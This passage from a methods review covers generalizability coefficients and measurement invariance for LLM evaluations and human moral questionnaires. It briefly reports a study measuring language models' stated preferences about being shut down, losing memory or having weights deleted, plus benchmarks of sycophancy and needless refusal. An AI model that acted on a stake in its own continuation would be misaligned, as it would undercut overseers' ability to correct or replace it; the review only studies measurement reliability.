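| The same 6 items treated as fixed, 10 prompts | 0.93 | 0.90 |

A coefficient of 0.44 gives little support for any ranking of the models. If all the effects are normally distributed, a test with this coefficient ranks two randomly chosen models correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using sixty items under one prompt raises this to 79%. Adding more items hardly helps, because the model × prompt variance stays at 0.10, so the coefficient cannot exceed 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. Using six items under each of ten prompts also takes 60 calls per model, but ranks 83% of pairs correctly.

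The best split of 60 calls lies between the two. For a fixed number of calls, the error is smallest when the ratio of items to prompts equals the ratio of the model × item variance to the model × prompt variance, which here is three to one. Fifteen items under four prompts give a coefficient of 0.78, and adding a fifth prompt raises it to 0.81.

The Φ of 0.49 for six items and ten prompts applies to a claim such as "this model rates disloyal acts at 2.3 on average", or to a comparison with a model that someone else tested on a different set of six scenes. Most of the additional error comes from the items, whose variance of 0.80 is divided by only six, so adding prompts would barely reduce it.

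The coefficient of 0.93 applies only to claims about these six items. For such claims, each model's particular reactions to the items are part of what the researcher wants to know, so the model × item variance, 0.30/6 = 0.05, counts as signal instead of error, and the coefficient is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.02). This supports the claim that model A rates these six acts more leniently than model B whatever the wording, but not that A rates disloyal acts more leniently in general, for which the coefficient is still 0.74. Because the same data give both coefficients, a published coefficient means little unless the researcher says which facets were random.

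The coefficient also depends on how much the models in the sample differ. If the variance between them were only 0.05 and the interactions stayed the same, six items and ten prompts would give a coefficient of 0.42 instead of 0.74, although the test would measure the gap between any two models just as precisely. The standard error of that gap is more useful for comparing two specific models. Here it is √(2 × 0.07) ≈ 0.37 scale points, so a gap of one point can be distinguished from measurement error, but a gap of 0.3 cannot.

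### Reliable about what

Huang reports generalizability coefficients of 0.79 to 0.97 for ratings of moral dilemmas, calculated separately for each configuration as the share of variance that lies between dilemmas. Each coefficient shows how well one randomly chosen question form preserves the order in which a single model ranks the dilemmas. Because the object of measurement is the dilemma, these coefficients are not directly comparable with the lower values in the invented example.

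In the invented example, the variance of the items within one model is 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10. The error in ordering them comes from the item × prompt interaction and the residual, which have a combined variance of 0.70. When ratings are averaged over ten prompts, the coefficient for ordering the items is 1.10/(1.10 + 0.07) = 0.94, compared with 0.74 for ordering the models. If all the models had the same universe score, the coefficient for ordering the models would be zero, but the coefficient for ordering the items would still be 0.94. Similarly, a question form that raises all of one model's ratings by a point moves that model above others without changing its ranking of the dilemmas. Huang's coefficients are therefore good evidence only that each model has a stable ranking of the dilemmas.

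Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, studied what eight models prefer for themselves, asking about 15 outcomes such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. The study used five instruments: a forced choice between two outcomes, a prediction of that choice, a direct question about exchange rates, and two tasks in which the model collects points until a stated penalty becomes too high. Hung ran each instrument five times. The balanced analysis covered only five models because refusals and unusable answers ruled out Claude, Llama and Hermes.

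The instruments have different units, so Hung standardised the scores within each combination of model and instrument. This removes any overall difference between models. What remains is each model's profile, meaning which outcomes it favours more than other models do. The model × outcome component was 0.0279, the three-way interaction with the instrument was 0.1963, and the residual between repetitions was 0.3279. The coefficient for a profile is therefore

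$$\frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25} \approx 0.35$$

Hung's D-study shows that extra calls would help more if they were used for new instruments than for repetitions. Doubling the repetitions to ten raises the coefficient to 0.38, and even unlimited repetitions would raise it only to 0.42. Doubling the number of instruments raises it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80, which Hung gives as the convention for decisions about individual cases, would require about 38 instruments.

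This projection assumes that each new instrument is drawn independently from the universe of possible instruments, which Hung's data make doubtful. Forced choice and the prediction of that choice correlated at 0.99, and the two point-collecting tasks correlated with each other at 0.86, but forced choice correlated with those tasks at only 0.01 and −0.29. Thirty-eight versions of a forced choice would agree with one another and still miss whatever the other tasks measure. If the families of instruments measure different things, averaging over all of them is also hard to justify, however many instruments are used.

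### Judge models as a source of variance

When models answer in free text, researchers often use another language model, called a judge, to score or classify the replies. The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions then become further facets. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes a framework for them called total evaluation error. For item *i*, prompt variant *p*, temperature *t*, judge *j* and repetition *r*, the score is

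$$Y = \mu + I_i + P_p + T_t + J_j + (IP)_{ip} + (IT)_{it} + (PT)_{pt} + (IJ)_{ij} + (PJ)_{pj} + \varepsilon_{iptj} + \rho_{iptjr}$$

Here ε covers the higher interactions and ρ the noise between repetitions. Leaving out the terms for temperature, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma^2_I}{n_I} + \frac{\sigma^2_P}{n_P} + \frac{\sigma^2_J}{n_J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{IP}}{n_I n_P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{IJ}}{n_I n_J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{PJ}}{n_P n_J} + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n_I n_P n_J} + \frac{\sigma^2_\rho}{n_I n_P n_J n_R}$$

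Messing applied this to AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether models' replies to hazardous requests are safe. Four models answered 36 requests, which gave 141 usable replies, and three judges rated every reply. Differences between the judges' averages contributed 43.8% of the variance of the mean, the item × judge interaction 16.7%, and the prompt × judge interaction 12.4%. The main effect of prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%.

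These are shares of the variance of an average over 141 replies. The formula divides the item × judge component by the number of replies as well as the number of judges, so for a single rating that component must be about 54 times as large as the judge component (16.7 × 141/43.8). Judges differ far more over particular replies than in their overall strictness, but those disagreements mostly average out across the replies.

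Adding replies doesn't average out differences in overall strictness. The published variance shares imply that with one judge and one prompt, about four fifths of the variance would remain however many replies the researcher added. Messing projects that, compared with one judge and one prompt, three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would raise the cost to 120 times the original but cut the error by only another 5%.

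A judge that is strict with every model lowers all the scores, but this effect cancels in a comparison if the same judges rate every model. Much of the 43.8% therefore contributes only to the absolute error. A judge that is stricter with one model's answers than with another's does distort the comparison, and Messing's equation has no separate term for that interaction, which the paper lists as a limitation. The size of the judge component is also uncertain. With three judges, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. However, Messing found that the judge terms together stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was removed.

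Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computing tasks, treating the harness (the software through which a model works on a task) as a prompt variant. The model × harness interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so the gap between two models under a single harness has a standard error of at least √2 × 3.5 ≈ 5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but they overlapped for all 16 once the interaction was included.

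### Why prompt shares differ so much

Messing's figure of under 0.5% for wording seems to contradict studies in which wording is one of the largest sources of variance. Messing cites Romanou and colleagues (2026), who attribute nearly half the variance in benchmark performance to input changes that preserve meaning. In Hung's data, 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes models' profiles changes with the instrument.

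Part of the explanation is that these studies vary different things. In the AILuminate data, the prompt variants are wordings of the judges' instructions, so the result doesn't show how the tested models would react to rewording. Hung changed the whole task, which goes far beyond a paraphrase and may alter the question itself. The artifact share that Schwager and colleagues computed also depends on which prompt components and personas they included.

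The range of prompts matters even within one experiment, because one faulty variant among five can turn prompts from a negligible facet into the dominant one. Messing also analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with four prompt variants under which accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. All the prompt terms together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average. A fifth variant omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of its responses were cut off. Messing excluded it because it did not keep the answer format constant. Including this variant and scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%.

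The choice of denominator has a similar effect. In the invented example, the main effect of the prompt is 0.05 out of a total of 2.15, or 2% of the variance of a single answer. Adding its interactions with model and item brings the share to 12%. If one model answers 60 items under one prompt, the absolute error variance of its average is 0.18, and the same three prompt terms make up 84% of it, because the average is taken over many items but only one prompt.

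Researchers therefore can't determine how many prompts a new study needs from the share of variance due to prompts in another study. They need to estimate the unstandardised variance components, above all the model × prompt interaction, in a pilot study that uses their own items, models and range of wordings. Messing likewise recommends a small crossed pilot, followed by a D-study to allocate the remaining calls.

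### What five models can show

The number of models affects how well we can estimate the coefficient, even though it doesn't appear in the formula. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise how a model works on a task, for example by splitting the task between several copies of the model.

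Gringras dropped Gemini 3 Pro from the generalizability analysis because it lacked usable results on one benchmark, which left five models and 80 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. With scaffolds and benchmarks as random facets, the generalizability coefficient for a composite safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval of 0 to 0.879 from resampling the models. The interval is so wide that the composite could be worthless for ranking models or quite good at it. Three alternative analyses gave coefficients of 0.00, 0.37 and 0.58, all with intervals that included zero.

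The invented example shows that we should expect such an interval. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.74, as it is with six items and ten prompts, and the interaction and residual variances are known exactly. If a researcher repeated the study many times with five new models each time, the middle 95% of the estimates would run from 0 to 0.91. With 22 models, the range would be 0.47 to 0.85. More answers per model would not narrow the range much. Resampling only five models is also crude, because each resample contains on average 3.4 different models.

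Gringras is right to treat the interval as a reason not to base deployment decisions on a composite score. The individual benchmarks may still be reliable, because the largest source of error was the model × benchmark interaction, at about 59% of the random variance, and the four benchmarks test different properties. A model can be truthful and still refuse too often. A moral score that averaged care, loyalty and authority would have the same weakness. The projected coefficient for eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks is 0.51, and by the same arithmetic, reaching 0.80 would take nearly 50 benchmarks. Reporting the properties separately would make more sense than running that many.

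Gringras also reports that benchmarks explained 15.1% of the variance in single outcomes and scaffolds only 0.5%. Both are main effects, so neither affects a comparison of models. When a scaffold split the sycophancy questions between several copies of a model, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. These shifts nearly cancel on average, but they changed the gap between the two models by 35.6 points.

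### Negative variances and Bayesian estimates

An estimate of model variance can be negative, although the true variance cannot. The simplest method subtracts the estimated error variance from the variance of the models' observed averages. In the invented example with six items and ten prompts, the expected error variance is 0.07 and the expected variance of the averages is 0.27, which leaves the true model variance of 0.20. But five models will sometimes have similar averages by chance, and in about one study in ten the variance of those averages falls below 0.07, which makes the estimate negative.

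Studies usually report negative variance estimates as zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, set them to zero before computing the coefficients, following Brennan and Cronbach. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) kept negative values while solving for the other components and replaced them only in the report. Keeping them during the calculation is better, because replacing one early distorts every component calculated from it. Either way, a zero in the final table may hide an interaction that the study was too small to detect, in which case the coefficient is too high because that interaction is missing from the error term.

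When Hung analysed each of the 15 outcomes separately, the model component was negative for four, including the deletion of a model's weights, and the table reports these as zero. Hung treats the zeros as a failure to separate the models from noise, but readers could easily mistake them for agreement between the models. For deletion, the model × instrument component was 0.683, the largest of all, so an average over five instruments has an error variance of about 0.16. The model component for human oversight, the outcome with the highest coefficient (0.894), was 0.154, and a real difference between models of that size could have gone undetected for deletion. The 0.894 also needs caution, because it is the highest of 15 coefficients from only five models and would probably be lower in a repetition.

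Bayesian estimation avoids negative variance estimates by using a prior that allows only variances of zero or more. It produces a distribution of plausible values for each variance component. Researchers can calculate a generalizability coefficient from every draw, which gives an interval for the coefficient too. Hardy and Kim (2026) used this approach in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, where sixteen language models rated transcripts of mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, with three prompting strategies. For each rating, they took the squared difference between the standardised score and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned. They then decomposed this error in a crossed design with transcript, rated aspect, model, prompt and their interactions as random effects.

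The median share was 7% for the model (95% interval 2% to 18%) and 2% for the prompt (95% interval 0% to 58%). The prompt's interval shows how large its effect might be, which a negative estimate cut off at zero would have hidden. Interactions involving the transcript had larger median shares, such as 19% for model × aspect × transcript.

The wide interval for prompts expresses uncertainty about one variance. Hardy and Kim interpret it as a sign of brittleness, meaning that prompts occasionally cause large errors without helping consistently, but it can't show that. With only three prompting strategies, it would be wide even if every prompt had the same small effect on every transcript. The interval for the seven rated aspects is similarly wide, from 1% to 62%. With so few levels, the prior can also strongly influence the result, so researchers should check whether another reasonable prior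 changes it. Evidence of brittleness would have to come from the interactions, and the 14% for model × prompt × transcript is a better argument for it.

### Ratios of noise to signal

Some studies use simpler measures than generalizability coefficients. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, including whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable. They used 30 system prompts, made up of ten descriptions of the respondent in three tones, and repeated one prompt with ten random seeds. For each model *m* and question *q*, they computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

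$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The ratio divides the sum of two standard deviations, that of one model's answers across seeds and that of its answers across prompts, by the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question. It exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 valid model-question pairs, and Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving such items out when drawing conclusions about a model's culture.

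Adding standard deviations overstates the noise. The variances of independent sources add, so the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of squares. If seeds and prompts each have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the models' averages have one of 1, the published formula gives a ratio of 1.2, while the correct one gives 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge the difference but argue that the sum is a conservative upper bound, so a ratio above 1 is a strict finding. However, overestimating noise makes it harder to declare a model reliable and easier to declare it unreliable, so a ratio above 1 is a less strict finding. The sum can be at most √2 ≈ 1.41 times too high, so the 14 pairs with ratios above 2 would stay above 1 under the correct formula, but those between 1 and 1.41 might not.

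The ratio has two further problems as a test of whether models differ. First, its numerator includes prompt effects that all the models share, and a shared shift doesn't change the gaps between models. On the cultural map that Nguyen and Ahmad drew from the answers, for example, both the friendly and the combative tone moved the models, on average, in the same direction. Second, the numerator applies to a single answer, while the positions on the map are averages over several prompts. When noise equals signal, one answer has a coefficient of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, but an average over ten independent prompts has a coefficient of 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91. Dropping every item with a ratio above 1 could therefore discard questions that separate the models well after averaging.

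Averaging over tones is less effective because there are only three. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. This model × prompt interaction supports Nguyen and Ahmad's warning against reading a model's exact position from one system prompt.

Some of the errors understate the noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a seed component of zero on every question because Nguyen and Ahmad could not vary its seed, so its ratios are lower limits. Medians can also hide unstable models. On the question about homosexuality, the median ratio was only 0.57, partly because four models always gave the highest rating. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its first answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad describe the ratio as a check on reliability, not validity.

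## What measurement invariance requires, and how moral questionnaires fare among people

A gap between two groups' scores can recur with every new prompt and item and still come from a questionnaire that works differently in each group. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied this problem in people for decades, mostly by comparing countries, languages and political camps. Researchers now apply their definitions and tests to language models. The results for people are also relevant to models, because if a moral questionnaire doesn't measure the same thing in two countries, there is little reason to assume it does in a person and a language model.

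### The definition

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave the problem its standard form. Let *x* be the answer to an item, η the respondent's level of the construct, and *g* the respondent's group. The item is invariant if, for every answer, level and group,

$$P(x \mid \eta, g) = P(x \mid \eta)$$

Measurement invariance means that once we know a respondent's level of the construct, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answer. For example, if two people from different countries are equally concerned about authority, they must be equally likely to rate the MFQ-2 statement "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue" a 5.

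A questionnaire can be invariant even if the two countries differ in their concern about authority and have very different average scores. Equal averages don't show that a questionnaire is invariant.

Nobody can observe η, so researchers need a model that connects it to the answers. The usual choice is a factor model, in which a latent variable (the factor) influences several items. For respondent *i*, item *j* and group *g*,

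$$x_{ij} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The intercept τ is the expected answer when η is zero. The loading λ is how much the expected answer rises when η rises by one unit. The residual ε is everything else that affects this answer, such as a respondent's quarrel with their parents or a misreading of the scale. If the intercept is 3 and the loading is 0.8, people whose concern for authority is one unit above zero give an average answer of 3.8.

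The intercept and the loading can each differ between groups. In a country where custom demands obedience to parents, even people who care little about authority in general may agree with the statement, which raises the intercept. Where people think of obedience to parents as a matter of affection, agreement may be only weakly related to their attitude to authority, which lowers the loading.

### Four levels of invariance

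Researchers test invariance one level at a time, and each level requires more to be equal than the one before. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, a review by Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), sets out what each level permits.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The structure only |
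| Metric | Also the loadings | Associations of the latent variable with other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Latent means |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | Variances of observed scores |

Under scalar invariance, respondents with the same η have the same expected answer. Meredith's definition covers the whole distribution of answers, so it also requires equal residual variances across groups. Suppose two groups have a latent variance of 1 and six items with loadings of 1, but the residual variance of each item is 0.5 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. The variance of the scale mean is 1 + 0.5/6 ≈ 1.08 in the first group and 1 + 1.5/6 = 1.25 in the second. The second group appears more divided, although the construct varies equally in both. Most studies don't test for equal residual variances because, as Leitgöb and colleagues explain, they have no direct consequences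 for comparing latent means or associations.

### Equal concern, unequal scores

Now suppose that two groups have exactly the same average concern for authority. All six items have a loading of 1, but two of them have intercepts 0.9 higher in the second group. The scale means then differ by

$$\frac{4 \times 0 + 2 \times 0.9}{6} = 0.3$$

although there is no difference in the construct. If scale scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 in each group, this is half a standard deviation. With 1,000 respondents per group it is also eleven standard errors, so a significance test would make the false difference look certain.

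Unequal loadings cause a different kind of error, one that depends on the level of the construct. Suppose all the intercepts are zero in both groups and all six loadings are 1, except that two are 0.4 in the second group. One more unit of concern then raises the scale mean by 1 in the first group but by (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.4)/6 = 0.8 in the second. If both groups have a latent mean of 2, their scale means are 2 and 1.6. If both have a latent mean of 1, their scale means are 1 and 0.8. The gap is 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so no fixed correction would work. Unequal loadings also change associations. If each step of religiosity raises concern for authority by 0.5 in both groups, it raises the scale mean by 0.5 in the first group and 0.4 in the second.

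We can't determine from the answers alone which items are biased. In the first example, the second group scores 0.9 higher on two items and the same on four. One explanation is that the groups are equally concerned with authority and the two items have intercepts that are 0.9 too high for the second group. Another, which fits the data equally well, is that the second group is 0.9 higher in concern for authority and the other four items have intercepts that are 0.9 too low. Researchers usually prefer the first explanation by convention, because it requires fewer items to have different intercepts.

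If all six intercepts were 0.9 higher, the data would look exactly like a real difference of 0.9 in concern for authority, and the questionnaire would pass every test. A general tendency to agree could have this effect when agreeing with any of the items counts as more concern for authority. Passing a test of scalar invariance therefore rules out biases that affect some items more than others, but not a bias that affects all items equally.

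### How researchers test the levels

The standard method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor, and a program estimates the parameters in all groups at once. For a group with latent mean α, latent variance ψ and residual covariance matrix Θ, the model implies these item means and covariances:

$$\mu_g = \tau_g + \Lambda_g\alpha_g, \qquad \Sigma_g = \Lambda_g\psi_g\Lambda_g' + \Theta_g$$

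The program searches for the parameters that make the model's predicted means and covariances as close as possible to the observed ones. The latent variable has no natural unit or zero point, so the researcher has to set both, for example by fixing one loading at 1 and the first group's latent mean at 0.

The researcher first fits the configural model, then constrains the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts, and so on. These models are nested: each is a special case of the one before, so adding a constraint cannot improve the fit. With six items, one factor and two groups, the metric model adds five constraints, because one loading is already fixed to set the factor's unit. The scalar model equates six intercepts but lets the second group's latent mean vary, which adds a net five more constraints.

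The χ² statistic measures the distance between the model and the data, and its increase from one model to the next tests the added constraints. In large samples this test rejects almost any constraint, because the part of χ² that comes from real misfit grows in proportion to the number of respondents. Researchers therefore also use indices that are less sensitive to sample size. For *G* groups with *N* respondents in total, and with χ² larger than its degrees of freedom *df*, two common ones are

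$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{G}\,\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df \times N}}, \qquad \text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi_0^2 - df_0}$$

RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, is the misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. CFI, the comparative fit index, compares the misfit with that of a baseline model (subscript 0) in which the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1. Hu and Bentler's simulations (1999) led to the usual standards for a single model, a CFI above 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.06. Simulations by Cheung and Rensvold (2002) and Chen (2007) suggested that CFI should fall by no more than about 0.01 from one level to the next. Many researchers also require RMSEA to rise by less than 0.015.

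Whether a questionnaire passes a test of measurement invariance can depend on the rule used. When researchers required the Turkish and English versions of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to have equal loadings, χ² rose by 52.7, above the 14.1 needed for significance at the 5% level with seven constraints. But CFI and RMSEA hardly changed, so the Turkish version passed under a rule that rejected equal loadings only if χ² rose significantly and these indices also worsened enough.

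CFI is misleading when the items correlate weakly, because the baseline model then fits almost as well as any other. A five-factor model of the MFQ-30 has 395 degrees of freedom, and its baseline has 435. If the model's RMSEA is 0.05 and the baseline's is 0.20, CFI is 1 − (0.05² × 395)/(0.20² × 435) ≈ 0.94, which would look nearly acceptable. If the baseline's RMSEA is only 0.10, CFI is about 0.77, which would look very poor, even though the model's misfit per degree of freedom is the same.

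Cheung and Rensvold simulated two groups, so their cut-offs for changes in fit may not suit a comparison of 27 groups. A small change in fit is also weak evidence of invariance if the configural model fitted badly, since both models are then wrong.

### Answers on a short scale

The linear factor model treats answers as continuous, but respondents can only choose whole numbers. Researchers often accept this approximation when there are five or more options. When there are fewer, or when many answers fall at one end of the scale, they can instead model a continuous response *x\** = λη + ε and use thresholds to divide it into answer categories, as in the cumulative regressions for ratings. Scalar invariance then requires equal thresholds as well as equal loadings.

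Whether the data look invariant can also depend on how the program scales the unobserved response *x\**. Because *x\** has no unit, the program fixes either its residual variance or its total variance at 1. Suppose that the loading and the residual variance are both 1 in two groups, while the latent variance is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. With the residual variance fixed, the loadings are equal. With the total variance fixed, they become 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, so the same data no longer look invariant.

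### When some items fail

Full scalar invariance is rare in cross-national surveys. Partial invariance, which Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén proposed in 1989, is one way to compare groups without it. The researcher lets the parameters of the faulty items differ between groups and estimates the latent means from the remaining items, which should number at least two. In the example with the two raised intercepts, this gives the correct latent difference of zero. The raw scale means would still differ by 0.3, so partial invariance justifies comparing latent means but not ordinary questionnaire scores.

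Simulation results on how well this works are mixed. Leitgöb and colleagues cite two studies in which partial invariance was insufficient and a later, more detailed one in which it performed as well as newer methods under various conditions. In practice, researchers often free parameters one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. In a small sample, this can fit the model to chance variation.

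The alignment method, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, automates the choice. It starts from the configural model and looks for the latent means and variances that leave the fewest large differences between the groups' loadings and intercepts. To do this, it minimises

$$F = \sum_j \sum_{g<h} w_{gh}\left[f(\lambda_{jg} - \lambda_{jh}) + f(\tau_{jg} - \tau_{jh})\right], \qquad f(d) \approx \sqrt{|d|}$$

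where the weights *w* depend on the sizes of the two groups. The square root makes one large difference cheaper than several small ones. In the example, a latent difference of zero leaves two intercept differences of 0.9, at a cost of 2√0.9 ≈ 1.9. A latent difference of 0.3 leaves two differences of 0.6 and four of 0.3, at a cost of about 3.7. Alignment therefore chooses zero, the correct answer. A method that minimised squared differences would choose 0.3 and so reproduce the error in the raw scores.

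If four of the six intercepts were raised, alignment would give the wrong answer for the same reason. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, a rule of thumb is that alignment should work if fewer than 20% of the parameters differ, though it has also succeeded when half did. Its success depends on whether the true pattern is also the simplest one. An aligned model always fits exactly as well as the configural model, so its fit is no evidence that the alignment is correct.

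A Bayesian alternative allows every parameter to differ slightly between groups. The researcher assumes that the differences come from a normal distribution around zero with a small variance, such as 0.01, which keeps about 95% of them within 0.2 of zero. This works well when there are many small differences that cancel out. It works less well when a few items differ a lot, because it pulls those items' parameters towards the average and distorts the others.

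### Moral foundations across populations

The least favourable result for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire comes from a 20-item short form, which about 8,000 people at universities and colleges in 27 countries answered in 2012. The researchers divided the countries into three sets of nine so they could revise the model in one set and test it in the next. In all nine countries of the first set, the five-factor model gave at least one correlation between two foundations above 1, which is impossible. Such estimates usually mean that the answers don't separate as many factors as the model contains.

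The researchers then revised the five factors to fit the data, while keeping them as close to the theory as possible. Only ten of the 20 items belonged mainly to the foundation they were written for. The revised model produced usable estimates in six of the nine countries in the second set, with 1,906 respondents.

| Constraint | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure | 0.870 | 0.065 |
| Equal loadings | 0.819 | 0.072 |
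| Equal intercepts | 0.621 | 0.100 |

Each step lowers CFI by far more than 0.01, and the step that holds intercepts equal, which comparisons of averages require, lowers it most. In the third set, the model ran in only two of nine countries. The country samples were small (139 to 411 people), each foundation had only four items, and everyone answered the items in the same order. These conditions make estimation harder but don't fully explain the failure, because two other questionnaires did better with respondents from the same survey.

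Dogruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, also used a short form in 30 societies, but found support for the five factors in both Western, industrialised societies and others. The loadings differed between these two blocs, so there was configural invariance without metric invariance. This supports the theory's list of foundations but doesn't justify comparing scores between the blocs. Combining societies into two blocs gives larger samples, which makes impossible estimates less likely, but it can't show whether societies within a bloc differ.

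The questionnaire does better within one country. Among 2,282 Swedish adults in nationally representative samples, the full MFQ-30 was mostly invariant across sex, age, education, income, religiosity and political groups. RMSEA was below 0.06 in every configural model, and CFI usually fell by less than 0.01 at each further step. Another fit index often indicated poor configural fit. In the education and income comparisons, this came mainly from people with very low education or income. Leaving them out improved the fit, but the results then no longer applied to them.

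The Swedish data also show how a test can fail because the researcher has merged two constructs. A subset of 607 people answered questions about liberty. Equating the intercepts of left-wing, centrist and right-wing respondents lowered CFI by about 0.03 when the model treated liberty as one factor, but by only 0.008 when a more detailed model separated freedom of lifestyle from freedom from government. The left and the right may value different kinds of liberty, which a single liberty score would hide.

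Invariance can fail even within a country. Davis and colleagues (2016), in *The Moral Foundations Hypothesis Does Not Replicate Well in Black Samples*, found equal loadings but unequal intercepts for Black and White students in the United States. In comparisons of men and women within 67 countries, loadings were equal in 96% to 99% of cases, but intercepts in only 55% to 86%.

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from their different criteria for success. The same questionnaire can be "stable" in the sense that the same five factors appear and "not comparable" in the sense that the intercepts differ. The rest of the disagreement comes from variation in questionnaire length, the number of groups and how different the groups are.

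The MFQ-2 avoids two suspected causes of the MFQ-30's failures of invariance. Atari and colleagues drew on 25 populations, whereas the MFQ-30 relied mostly on Western respondents. The MFQ-2 also uses a single response format. The MFQ-30 uses more than one, so its items can correlate because they share a format rather than a moral foundation. These changes make invariance more plausible, but comparing group averages still requires testing whether the intercepts are equal across those groups.

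### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in 15 languages

Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*, analysed about 18,000 people's answers to the scale's nine items. They compared the English version, answered by 6,325 people, with 14 translations, whose samples ranged from 399 people (Greek) to 2,605 (German). They preregistered the analysis and excluded anyone who failed simple attention checks, such as a question about being born on February 30th.

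When tested in each language separately, the two-factor model of instrumental harm and impartial beneficence fit some languages better than others, with a CFI of 0.92 in English, 0.98 in Greek and 0.77 in Hungarian. The French, Italian, Russian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish translations had the same factor structure as the English version, and all but the Russian one also had equal loadings. None had equal intercepts, so the study does not support ranking populations by their raw scores.

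The Greek version failed the configural test even though it fitted the model better than the English version did. Oshiro and colleagues shuffled the language labels among respondents 1,000 times and refitted the model each time, to see how much misfit would arise if the groups shared one structure. The model can therefore pass if it is wrong in the same way in both languages, but not if it is wrong in different ways. The Greek differences seem to have been minor, since the data suggested only three significant changes to the model, against 21 each for Chinese, Polish and German, but all four versions were classed as "not invariant".

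Effect sizes are more informative. Oshiro and colleagues estimated how much of the difference in raw totals came from items working differently across languages. For the five-item impartial beneficence scale, the distortion relative to English was 0.28 points in French, or less than 0.06 per item. In Chinese it was 5.04 points, or about one point per item on a seven-point scale. Marraffini and colleagues called averages similar if they fell within a margin of that size. The Chinese estimate is less certain than the French one because it assumes a two-factor structure that the Chinese version did not share with the English.

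Alignment helped only partly. Across English and the six translations with the same structure, the method flagged nine of the 35 combinations of version and impartial-beneficence item (26%), just over the 25% the researchers took as the limit for adequate performance. For instrumental harm, it flagged four of 28. The Turkish version had six flagged items out of nine, and the French and Slovak versions had none.

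### Does non-invariance invalidate a comparison?

If researchers compared only groups that passed these tests, they would have to give up many cross-national comparisons. The political scientist Christian Welzel considers this a mistake. In a reply to a critic (Welzel 2016, *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*), he objected that methodologists judge a scale by its "internal coherence" (how its items relate to one another) and disqualify scales with strong and meaningful "external linkages" to the things they should predict.

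Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that non-invariance often arises from the arithmetic of scales with fixed end points, not from differences in how people understand the items. For example, suppose that in two countries the log-odds of answering "yes" to a yes/no item rise by one with each unit of conviction. In the first country, where half the people say yes, one more unit raises the probability of "yes" by about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the second, where 90% say yes, the increase is only about 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A linear factor model would therefore give a much lower loading in the second country, even though everybody reads the question in the same way.

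Welzel and his co-authors also regard a value index as formative, meaning that the sum of the items defines the construct, as income and education might define social status. The factor model is reflective, because it treats the construct as the cause of the answers. The items of a formative index don't have to correlate, so a test based on their correlations would be irrelevant.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, dispute each of these arguments. They find too little theoretical justification for calling the index formative, and point out that doing so makes an index harder to validate. They reject the claim about correlations near the ends of a scale because a model with thresholds or a logistic curve already allows for the flattening in the yes/no example, so it could find the two countries invariant. They also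 argue that external linkages can't replace a test of invariance, because comparing a score's correlates across countries already assumes that the score is comparable. They give two examples in which ignoring non-invariance distorted the conclusions.

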